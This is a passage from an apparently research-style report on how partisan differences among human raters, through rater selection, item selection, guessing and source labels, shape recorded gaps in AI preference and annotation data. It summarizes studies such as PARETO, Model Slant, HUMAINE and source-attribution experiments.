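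Participants seemed to recognize a balanced response as fair even when they would rather read their own side's case, but they thought a response that left out the other side entirely was about as fair, provided it was on their side. If they had taken "fair" to mean even-handed, the balanced response should have scored much higher. A developer who asks raters about fairness may therefore see little resistance to balanced responses, but also get little warning about slanted ones that the raters agree with.

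Stray originally defined approval by asking people "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" and explicitly not whether the response was the text they wanted. The main results in PARETO use the plainer statement "I approve of this AI response", which participants could read either way. The researchers argue that the choice of wording matters little, because answers to all seven statements were positively correlated and the balanced response did best on each. Earlier research on news credibility similarly found that ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness rose and fell together. However, participants in PARETO rated all the statements on one screen, right after reading the response, so their overall impression could have influenced every answer and made the questions look more interchangeable than they are.

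The wording of the question made more of a difference in a smaller study. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Some responses were offensive because the model had no safety filtering. Conservatives rated the responses about 27% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and for emotional awareness. (The figure comes from a statistical model for ordered ratings, so it probably describes odds, not points on the scale.) But when the same people rated the same responses for toxicity, helpfulness or stereotypical bias, the researchers found no significant political difference.

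Political orientation also explains only part of why raters disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Two liberals reading the same response often gave it different scores, and any difference between the average liberal and the average conservative is in addition to that variation.

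### Which party does the response favor?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put questions on 30 political topics to 24 language models and had Americans compare the responses in pairs, without the models' names. Participants said whether a response was slanted toward one party and, if so, which. The study covers 180,126 assessments by 10,007 people, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*.

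*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean in nearly all the models' responses. Republicans saw a stronger lean, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. When the question was whether to keep the death penalty, participants saw a left lean in the answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, which said that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable, and did not mention deterrence or victims' families.

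The researchers repeated the study with newer models in late summer 2025. This time Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five major models, and Republicans again saw more of it than Democrats or independents did (Hall, 2025, *AI's Political Architecture*).

If the hostile media effect had driven these ratings, Democrats should have rated the responses as right-leaning. Many of them instead saw a left lean, even though the responses presumably suited them, so the participants were probably reacting to a real feature of the text. The two parties disagreed mostly about how strong the lean was.

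Perceived slant doesn't always predict approval. A Democrat may notice that a response leans left and still approve of it. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant and still please nobody. In late summer 2025, participants rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models, yet in PARETO both sides approved of a later version of Grok nearly equally. The model may have changed between the two studies, but both results could also be true of the same model.

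Unlike an approval rating, a slant rating also depends on what the rater believes about the parties. Suppose Democrats average 3 and Republicans 7 on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, and a response sits at 4.5. The response leans slightly left, because the midpoint between the parties is 5. But a Republican who wrongly thinks Democrats average 1 would put the midpoint at 4 and see the same response as leaning slightly right.

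Republicans saw more of a left lean in the AI responses than Democrats did. If they had judged slant from the midpoint between the parties and exaggerated how far left Democrats are, they should have seen less. They may be judging partly by the distance from their own position, or they may expect AI models to be liberal. Either way, this kind of false polarization does not explain the gap between the parties' slant ratings, although it could be making the gap smaller.

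The two studies seem to conflict on whether people want to hear their own side. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to responses judged unslanted than to responses slanted either way. In PARETO, people slightly preferred responses that argued their own side. One reason may be that Hall's participants saw two responses together, which made a missing argument easier to notice, while PARETO's participants saw one response per issue. Hall's slant and quality ratings may also have influenced each other, if people who thought a response was poor were quicker to call it slanted. PARETO avoids that problem because its researchers decided in advance which responses were one-sided.

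The results agree, at least, on the effect of balance. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant, particularly Republicans, and rated the responses as better. The neutral responses contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". Harrison also reports Hall's warning that people may see a factually wrong response as neutral, or a correct one as slanted.

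### From opposing sides to opposing parties

PARETO's gaps separate people who disagree about a particular policy, and Democrats and Republicans do not divide that neatly. Most participants in PARETO took a liberal position on some of their four issues and a conservative position on others. The gap between the parties should therefore be smaller than the gap between the sides. If party affects ratings only through people's positions on the issue, then

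$$\text{party gap} = (p_D - p_R) \times \text{side gap}$$

where $p_D$ and $p_R$ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who take the liberal side. Suppose those shares are 80% and 30%. The 0.28 gap on a response that argues the liberal case shrinks to 0.14 between the parties, and the 0.12 gap on GPT's ordinary answers shrinks to 0.06. The real party gaps could be larger, because a Republican who favors a higher minimum wage may still dislike a response that sounds like a Democrat wrote it.

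People who disagree about an issue thus also disagree about a response that takes a side on it, but much less about one that presents both sides. The setting also left little room for two errors that could inflate these gaps. Participants saw no model name or party label, although they could guess a political side from the arguments, and their approval ratings expressed their own views.

Neither study asked participants to predict how the other side would rate a response, so neither can show whether participants exaggerated the disagreement.

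## How do the choice of raters and the choice of questions change the recorded gap?

The two large studies of AI responses recruited thousands of Americans and asked them about contested political issues. Most developers instead use whichever raters a platform supplies, and the items they rate may be anything from abusive comments to travel plans. The choice of raters and the choice of items can both change the recorded gap between the parties, even if every rater answers honestly.

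### The politics of rater platforms

Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, uses a recent benchmark in which 47% of Americans are Democrats, 43% are Republicans and 10% are independents. The party figures include people who lean toward each party.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, seem to be more Democratic than that. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of how crowds can help fight misinformation, reports that of 200 American workers, 46% were Democrats, 28% Republicans and 23% independents. If the independents leaned equally toward each party, the split would be about 58% to 40%. That sample has a margin of error of around seven points, but Sabin-Miller and colleagues also found that their Mechanical Turk workers leaned liberal. They tried to correct this by inviting only self-identified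 conservatives, but responses stalled long before the two sides were equal.

Prolific, which many academics use to find survey participants, also leans liberal, though less clearly. For its *AIMS Survey 2024*, the Sentience Institute put the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from Ipsos and other commercial panels. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the Prolific sample averaged 2.83 and the other sample 3.14, according to *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*. The institute had paid for Prolific's "representative sample", but the standard version of that product matches the population only on age, sex and ethnicity. Customers who want a match on party have to choose a different version.

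Even party quotas can leave an imbalance. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) used Prolific's party quotas and got 31% Democrats, 43% independents and 26% Republicans. The Democratic share rose when the researchers asked which party people generally leaned toward, because some of the independents leaned Democratic.

A pool with the right party balance can also contain unusually committed partisans, and there are some signs of this. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization*, warn that online panels tend to attract people interested in politics, which may make partisans look more hostile to each other than they are. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives on Prolific, and their sample had a larger share of Democrats and Republicans and a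 smaller share of independents than the country as a whole. In the Sentience Institute's comparison, political views on Prolific were also about 14% more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.22 against 1.07).

None of this proves that partisans on these platforms hold more extreme views. A large group of very liberal members would increase the spread without making the Republicans any more conservative, and someone can follow politics closely and still hold moderate opinions. Republicans may still be harder to represent than Democrats. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared 13,053 people from nine online sources with a long-running academic election survey. According to an online summary of the paper, all nine samples differed more from that survey for Republicans than for Democrats.

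### A lopsided pool and an engaged pool

A pool with too many raters from one party distorts the data differently from a pool with too many politically engaged raters. In the earlier landlord example, 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans would approve of the response. Suppose that a third of each party is highly engaged in politics, and that 80% of the engaged Democrats and 40% of the engaged Republicans approve. Among everyone else, 65% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans approve.

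| Rater pool | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parties, one third engaged | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Five Democrats for every three Republicans, one third engaged | 70% | 50% | 62.5% | 20 points |
| Equal parties, two thirds engaged | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |

Adding Democrats to the rater pool moves the average toward the Democratic view but does not change the gap between the parties. The average shifts by the change in the Democratic share of the pool multiplied by the gap, here 0.125 × 20 = 2.5 points. An imbalance like Mechanical Turk's is therefore a minor problem for most items, but it would shift the average by 7.5 points on an item where the parties were 60 points apart.

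Adding engaged partisans to the pool increases the gap by half. The average stays at 60% only because the numbers in the example are symmetrical. Checking that the pool has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not reveal the problem.

Evidence from these platforms mostly applies to academic datasets. According to Lambert's textbook, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and who those workers are is still an open question in the field. Many annotators also live outside the United States, where being a Democrat or a Republican means little.

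### Few datasets record politics

Calculating the recorded gap requires knowing the raters' politics, which most datasets don't report. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about their raters' demographics. Thirty-three report age and 33 report gender, but only three report political leanings.

One large preference dataset, HUMAINE, does include party. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They built it at Prolific with 23,404 participants from the United States and Britain. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, on any topic they liked, and then said which was better. The researchers recruited separate groups of Democrats, Republicans and independents, along with supporters of five British parties, and ranked 28 models.

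Raters' politics made a fairly small difference to how models ranked. A model's rank within a political group differed from its overall rank by 1.5 places on average, compared with 2.8 places for age groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of the 1.5-place difference is probably due to chance, because the average model appeared in fewer than 200 comparisons per group and many models were nearly tied.

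Participants also compared the models on "trust, ethics and safety", where moral disagreement might be expected. They called 65% of those comparisons a tie, against 10% when they judged the models overall, probably because people who choose their own topics rarely have a conversation that raises an ethical problem. HUMAINE therefore gives some idea of how much politics matters in ordinary use, but the same people would probably produce a very different figure if the questions were about abortion.

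### Selecting the items that divide people

The effect of choosing contested items can be very large. Imagine 1,000 prompts that represent everything users ask.

| Type of prompt | Number | Average gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Practical requests, such as code and recipes | 700 | 1 point |
| Prompts that touch on politics | 200 | 8 points |
| Contested moral questions | 100 | 30 points |

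The average gap over all 1,000 prompts is 5.3 points. Keeping only the most divisive tenth of the prompts raises the average to 30 points, even though the raters' answers are the same.

Selecting the items with the largest measured gaps can also exaggerate disagreement, because some of those gaps are large by chance. Suppose the true gap is 5 points on every item, and 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans rate each one. If about half of the raters approve, the measured gaps will scatter around 5 points with a standard deviation of about 10. The tenth of items with the largest measured gaps will average about 23 points. If new raters judged those same items, the average would drop to about 5.

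Researchers have good reasons to pick divisive items. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) studied why people disagree about offensive language, so they needed comments that divide people. They drew their 4,554 items from social media comments that earlier annotators had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Half came from a selection centered on 0.5, where those annotators had disagreed most. Another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed moral sentiments.

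They were not selecting for partisan disagreement, and their 4,309 participants came from 21 countries. But this kind of selection makes large partisan gaps possible. If two equally sized parties rate a comment, the parties can differ by at most 10 points when 5% of all raters call it offensive, but by as much as 100 points when 50% do.

In 2022, Sap and colleagues linked annotators' political beliefs to their toxicity ratings. Davani and colleagues cite this work as part of a limited literature on why groups of annotators disagree. In their own study, people's moral concerns, especially about care and purity, partly accounted for the differences between regions. American liberals and conservatives differ on both, so the same concerns could also explain partisan differences in toxicity ratings.

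Some teams do the opposite and discard items on which annotators disagreed. *Web(er) of Hate* counts nine datasets made this way. Discarding these items removes real partisan disagreement along with careless mistakes, so a reader of the finished dataset would conclude that the parties agree more than they do.

### The choice of responses

In preference data, the recorded gap also depends on which responses raters choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the dataset can't record this difference.

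Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, including the United States, about their preferences among responses that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same everyday prompts in English, nearly all their answers favored secular over traditional values, and personal autonomy over economic and physical security. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

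Developers commonly get candidate responses by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses made this way included one that expressed traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

A dataset built in the usual way may therefore understate moral disagreement. The more varied responses should widen the recorded gap, which is an improvement if the aim is to find out what people want. But they will overstate how far the parties disagree about the answers models normally give.

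### How much recorded disagreement is settled opinion?

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have opinions to report, and they arrange answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers from people who have no preference but have to click on something. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones people form on the spot, so they carry some information but may change with the wording. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay fairly stable. Answers can also be measurement artifacts, which arise when a rater misreads the task.

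To place an answer on the spectrum, a researcher can check whether the same rater answers similarly when the item is repeated, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order. Comparing the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value also helps.

These checks don't detect raters who understand the same word differently, which could matter for partisan gaps. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both pass every check. If Democrats and Republicans understood "harmful" differently, their ratings would show a stable gap that looked like moral disagreement but came from their different definitions of the word.

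Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of the checks to two datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent answers, not all of PRISM. One rater had scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, but a greeting is unlikely to divide the parties. On exchanges that involved values, most of the inconsistent answers were constructed preferences.

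In the other dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help tampering with a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Raters who were less consistent than average were also more lenient, giving harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

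This result does not show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they are paying attention. If raters found most of the prompts fairly harmful, this ceiling could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The 18.6% also doesn't measure partisan distortion. Ideology explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency, which suggests that both parties give unreliable answers at similar rates. If those answers lower both parties' harm scores by about the same amount, the gap doesn't change.

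### When noise widens a gap

Suppose that a share $q$ of each party has no settled view of a response but rates it anyway, while the others answer as the party would on reflection. If $g_D$ and $g_R$ are the shares of these undecided Democrats and Republicans who approve, then

$$\text{recorded gap} = (1-q) \times \text{actual gap} + q\,(g_D - g_R)$$

If undecided raters choose at random, $g_D$ and $g_R$ are equal and the last term is zero. With a fifth of raters undecided, a 20-point gap then shrinks to 16, as in the earlier coin-tossing example. If they instead choose based on which side the response seems to favor, and 90% of undecided Democrats but only 10% of undecided Republicans approve, the last term adds 16 points and the recorded gap is 32.

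Random answers can also occasionally widen a gap, if they come mostly from one party. If 90% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans approve, but a fifth of the Republicans answer by coin toss, the recorded Republican share falls to 74% and the gap grows from 10 points to 16. The PluriHarms results make this one-sided pattern less likely, at least for the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured.

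### Answering to support a side

Political scientists have studied directional answers mainly through questions of fact. Hannon's *Disagreement or Badmouthing?* describes a survey in which almost 700 Americans looked at photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and said which photo had more people. Among Trump supporters with college degrees, 26% picked the photo of Trump's inauguration, which was visibly emptier. Hannon doubts that they believed this and thinks they were showing support for Trump. Researchers call this expressive responding, or cheerleading.

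One way to test for exaggeration is to pay people for correct answers, as Puryear and colleagues did with their 50-cent bonus. Hannon reports that small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by at least 60% in experiments by Bullock and colleagues in 2015. When participants could also earn a smaller amount for saying they did not know, the gap fell by 80% to 100%. Prior, Sood and Khanna also found a significant reduction that year.

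Peterson and Iyengar, however, found that cheerleading inflated the gap only modestly. Hannon responds that they offered less money and asked about more divisive issues. Some participants may even have turned down the payment to show loyalty. This could be right, but it makes the cheerleading theory hard to test, since a gap that remains when participants are paid would then also count as evidence of cheerleading.

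Neil Levy and Robert Ross raised the opposite worry, that paid participants might say whatever they expect the researchers to count as correct. In that case the payments would hide real disagreement. Hannon thinks this is unlikely in the 2015 experiments, because they included questions with no obvious mainstream answer, such as whether unemployment had gone up.

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, reduced the gap without payments. In 2017 they asked 1,253 Mechanical Turk workers nine factual questions on topics such as voter fraud and global warming. In a version that imitated commercial polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. When the researchers added a "don't know" option and told people it was fine not to know, the difference fell 40%, to 21 points. When they also counted only confident answers as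 knowledge, the remaining difference fell by about half.

They conclude that most of the inflation comes from people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favor. Prior and colleagues had attributed it to people who know the answer and deliberately give the wrong one. The new result supports the guessing explanation, although part of the drop may be mechanical, because both changes reduce the number of answers that count as correct and so leave less room for a gap. The measure also treats someone who is confidently wrong the same as someone who has no idea, so a smaller gap in knowledge does not mean that the parties' beliefs are equally close.

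Guessing seems the more likely problem for AI ratings as well. A rater who has to choose between two answers about tariffs and can't tell which is better may well pick the one that sounds like their own side. In HUMAINE, raters could call a tie, and on ethics they usually did. If they had been required to pick a winner, they would have had to choose on some other basis, which on a political topic could be party loyalty.

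The estimates from these experiments do not apply to moral judgments. Researchers cannot pay raters for correctly judging whether a response about abortion is fair, because there is no answer key. A Republican who gives such a response the lowest score may be showing support for their side, sincerely condemning the response, or both. Researchers can learn more by changing only what raters believe about the source of the same text.

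## Do raters mark down a response they think comes from the other side?

A Republican may give a response a lower rating because it seems to come from a Democrat, or from an AI model with Democratic leanings. The rating alone cannot show this, because the Republican may instead disagree with what the response says.

### Why the source has to be random

A researcher can't measure this effect by showing everyone the same response, asking who they think wrote it, and comparing the ratings of people who guessed differently. People who dislike a response may guess that the other side wrote it because they dislike it. Suppose 100 Republicans read the landlord response from the earlier example, and 50 approve of it and 50 don't, purely because of what it says. They then guess who wrote it.

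| | Approve | Disapprove | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that a Democrat wrote it | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Guess that someone else wrote it | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The guesses had no effect on anyone's rating, even though the 60-point difference looks like a large source penalty. The difference comes from each person's own reaction to the text, so adjusting for age, education or strength of partisanship would not reliably remove it.

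The way around this is to tell a random half of the Republicans that a Democrat wrote the response, and tell the other half nothing. Apart from chance, the two halves then differ only in what they have heard about the source. If $Y(s)$ is the rating that a Republican would give the response with source label $s$, and $E$ stands for the average over all Republicans, then

$$\text{source penalty} = E[Y(\text{no label})] - E[Y(\text{Democratic label})]$$

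The unlabeled group matters because people may also rate a statement higher when they think it comes from their own side. In *The source attribution effect* (2018), Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues showed German-speaking atheists and Christians quotations from Greek philosophers, either without a source or labeled as Bible verses. The biblical label raised Christians' agreement from 3.90 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale and hardly changed that of atheists (3.59 to 3.63). The gap between the groups more than doubled, entirely because Christians agreed more. Without the unlabeled group, the researchers could easily have mistaken the wider gap for a penalty from the atheists.

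People who see no label may still guess a source, so these experiments measure how much a label adds to whatever readers already suspect.

### Ten coders and 200 Austrian statements

Political scientists often have people classify statements from election manifestos, a task much like annotating text for an AI developer. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested whether party labels affect this work. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos published between 1986 and 2013 and removed the party names. Ten coders then read all 200, each statement shown with a randomly chosen party label or none. For example, a coder might see the promise of a "modern and objective immigration policy" attributed to "we Greens", to one of three other parties or to no party. The coders classified each statement as positive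 or negative about immigration and multiculturalism, or as neutral or unclear.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, re-estimated the results from these 2,000 judgments before repeating the experiment with language models. They used an ordered logit, a model for ordered answers, here negative, neutral and positive. Each coefficient is the amount a label adds to the log-odds of a more positive answer, compared with no label. To illustrate the coefficients, the table applies them to a hypothetical statement that coders would call positive 40% of the time without a label.

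| Label | Coefficient | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Greens | +0.96 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Social Democrats (center left) | −0.01 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| People's Party (center right) | +0.01 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Freedom Party (radical right) | −0.75 | 24% | 28% | 48% |

The effects of the Green and Freedom Party labels are far too large to be due to chance, since each coefficient has a standard error of 0.20. (The sign of the Freedom Party coefficient means that coders were more likely to choose the anti-immigration category when they saw that label. The published abstract has "less likely", which appears to be a slip.) The labels of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have missed one about half as large as the Freedom Party's. The sample of ten coders is also small.

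None of this requires hostility. The coders were judging what a statement meant, and a "modern" immigration policy could mean easier entry or stricter control. A sensible reader combines the words with what they know about the speaker:

$$\text{log-odds of a positive meaning} = \text{evidence from the words} + \text{expectation from the party}$$

When a statement is vague, readers interpret it by what they expect the party to say. Even a loyal Freedom Party voter would presumably expect the party to want less immigration, and could read the statement that way without disliking anyone. Labels mattered only for the two parties at the ends of the spectrum, which is consistent with this explanation because their positions on immigration were probably the clearest.

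Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also conclude that coders relied on labels when statements were ambiguous. Inference could produce this pattern, but so could a penalty based on dislike. If coders would call a clear statement positive 97% of the time without a label, a coefficient of −0.75 lowers that only to 94%, whatever the reason for the shift. The same coefficient would lower the percentage more for an ambiguous statement.

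Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, a paper on how AI systems should treat sources, argues that ignoring the source is not a neutral default. When readers cannot check a claim themselves, who makes it and what they stand to lose are relevant. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may deserve extra credit for going against its usual position. But Loi also wants to judge the source separately from the strength of the argument, and a single overall rating combines the two.

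In the Austrian experiment, the party labels were random, so relying on them could only make coders less accurate. In ordinary annotation, a true label could help a coder whose idea of the party is roughly right. But it would mislead a coder who has an exaggerated idea of the party's positions (false polarization), even if the coder has no ill will toward the party.

### The same quotation under different names

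Feedback raters usually judge how good a response is, which is closer to agreeing or disagreeing with a statement than to classifying it. In the week before the 2016 presidential election, Hanel and colleagues asked 623 Americans on Mechanical Turk how much they agreed with 16 quotations, half from Democratic politicians and half from Republicans. They chose quotations that did not obviously belong to either party, such as Hillary Clinton's remark that American politics is "always an open competition". Some participants saw the real speakers' names, some saw names from the opposite party, and some saw no names.

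The next table shows how a name changed agreement, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with no name. The figures, calculated from the researchers' regression results, are for two people on opposite sides, each about one standard deviation from the middle of the political scale.

| Real speakers | Reader | With a Democrat's name | With a Republican's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Leans Democratic | +0.62 | −0.60 |
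| Democrats | Leans Republican | −0.82 | +0.26 |
| Republicans | Leans Democratic | +0.83 | −0.51 |
| Republicans | Leans Republican | −0.89 | +0.19 |

Without names, the Republican-leaning reader agreed slightly more with both sets of quotations, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. With names, the two readers were 1.1 to 1.3 points apart, and which of them agreed more depended on the name shown and hardly at all on who had really said the words. If these were ratings in a dataset, the names would have roughly tripled the recorded gap.

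Both readers marked a quotation down by 0.5 to 0.9 points when it carried a name from the other party, and marked it up when the name came from their own. A Democrat's name changed both readers' ratings more than a Republican's did. Perhaps some quotations already sounded a little Republican (Hanel and colleagues mention that a few were patriotic), so readers learned less from a Republican's name.

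These effects are probably larger than any in preference data, because half of the quotations came from Clinton and Trump and participants read them a few days before choosing between the two. A follow-up study suggests that the size of the effect depends on which politician is named. In that study, 632 British participants read statements of widely shared values, such as the importance of treating everyone equally, attributed to the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn, the Conservative leader Theresa May, or nobody. Corbyn's name raised agreement among Labour supporters and lowered it among Conservatives. May's name did not significantly change the gap between them. Hanel and colleagues think this is because Corbyn was the more polarizing leader.

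In the British study, the names changed how strongly people agreed with the statements, but average agreement with each one stayed above the middle of the scale in every condition. A developer who only asked whether raters approve might barely notice such an effect. It would matter more when raters compare two similar responses. If a rater would otherwise score them 5.8 and 5.5, taking 0.4 points off the first because of its source reverses the preference.

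### Disbelief, dislike and a changed meaning

The participants in these studies may have marked down the other side's words out of dislike, but another possible explanation is that they understood the words differently. Hanel and colleagues raise this possibility, which seems plausible for a vague remark about open competition but less so for the statement that everyone should be treated equally.

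People may also think the other side is less reliable. The Berlin School of Economics describes an experiment in which researchers tested 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans on factual statements and kept only the statements on which the two parties were equally accurate. Other participants then estimated each party's credibility on these statements, and rated their own party about 9 percentage points higher. Someone with this belief could mark down a source from the other party in good faith, but the belief is still wrong and may come from loyalty to their own party.

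Fear of what other party members might think does not seem to explain much of the effect. In the British study, the names had no larger effect on people who worried about criticism from their own side, or on people who trusted their party's leaders more.

Reading more carefully doesn't seem to help either. In the American study, Hanel and colleagues told some participants to think carefully about each quotation and made them wait five seconds before moving on, and told others to answer quickly. The names had much the same effect on both groups. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports a similar result from two large experiments on party cues. Effortful thinking did not reduce the influence of the cues, but information about the policy did.

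This gives some reason to expect smaller source penalties for AI responses than for one-line quotations. A 150-word answer about the minimum wage usually explains what the policy would do, so the rater needs to rely less on the source. Penalties should also be small on topics unrelated to the parties. Hanel and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Wyer in which the source of an argument strongly affected Democrats' and Republicans' views on legalizing euthanasia, but had little or no effect on their views about credit requirements for students. A rater is therefore unlikely to mark down working code because it seems to come from a Democrat.

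### When partisans choose what to judge

Unlike participants in these experiments, social media users choose which posts to judge. Birdwatch, which Twitter later renamed Community Notes, let ordinary users flag tweets as misleading, explain why, and rate each other's explanations. Allen, Martel and Rand studied it in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to a summary in later work by Martel (2024), participants were more likely to flag posts from the other side and more likely to rate fact-checks from their own side as high quality.

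Many users seem to have been flagging real problems. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged tweets, and for 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading. Agreement from one fact-checker is a fairly lenient test, however.

Correct flags can still add up to a distorted dataset. Suppose each party posts 100 misleading tweets, and a group of Democratic users flags 60 of the Republican tweets and 10 of the Democratic ones. Every flag is correct, but someone who counts them would conclude that Republicans mislead people six times as often as Democrats do. Martel warns that partisans may go further and flag content merely because it comes from the other side.

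Birdwatch can't show how large the source penalty is, because the tweets weren't randomly assigned to authors. Users may have reacted to the author, the content, or both. The selection problem is also less serious for paid raters, who have to judge every item they are given. It could return if raters can skip items, or if a developer trains on optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chat app.

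### A warning about ChatGPT

Most AI responses don't come from a politician or a party, so raters can only penalize them for the politics they attribute to the model or the company behind it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how people respond when told that a model favors the other side. They recruited 2,144 Americans on Prolific who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

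Before the conversation, a random quarter of the participants read nothing. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. For half of these, the text also included a photograph and facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both donations were real, so the researchers could suggest opposite loyalties to the two groups without lying.

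| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | |
| Training data favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The margin of error on the 28% loss runs from 16% to 40%. Fewer participants also gave up the belief entirely, 22% of those who saw the stronger warning compared with 34% of those who read no warning. The general warning about bias made almost no difference. Participants were therefore reacting to the supposed political side, and a reminder that AI makes mistakes would not have had the same effect.

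Trust in AI chatbots in general fell by 0.10 standard deviations, while participants' opinion of how persuasive ChatGPT had been fell by 0.31. The persuasiveness measure is the closest in the experiment to a feedback rating, but participants did not all judge the same text. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and ChatGPT answered what they wrote, so some of the drop may reflect a more quarrelsome conversation rather than participants' view of the source.

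DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the model might lean toward the other side, and anyone who took this warning seriously had a good reason to be more careful. The experiment shows that a partisan reputation reduces a model's influence, but it doesn't show whether the participants discounted the model's arguments too much.

The warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, and the small difference between the parties could be due to chance. But each participant read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, whereas a real model may have a reputation for bias against only one. Among participants who read no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against them. If only Republicans marked down responses because of their source, the recorded gap would widen on any response that Democrats already liked better.

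This effect may be small for now, because most participants who had read nothing had no strong views about ChatGPT's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect this to change as politicians from both parties accuse AI models of bias.

### An experiment inside preference collection

None of these experiments varies the supposed politics of an AI response while raters produce preference data. The most similar is *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025), because it also made people choose between two texts. The researchers showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of news headlines with randomly assigned outlets, and asked half of them which headline in each pair was more trustworthy. Participants chose headlines from an outlet on their own side, such as Fox News for Republicans, 64% of the time, compared with 40% for headlines from an opposing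 outlet and 41% for those from a fictitious source called "AI News".

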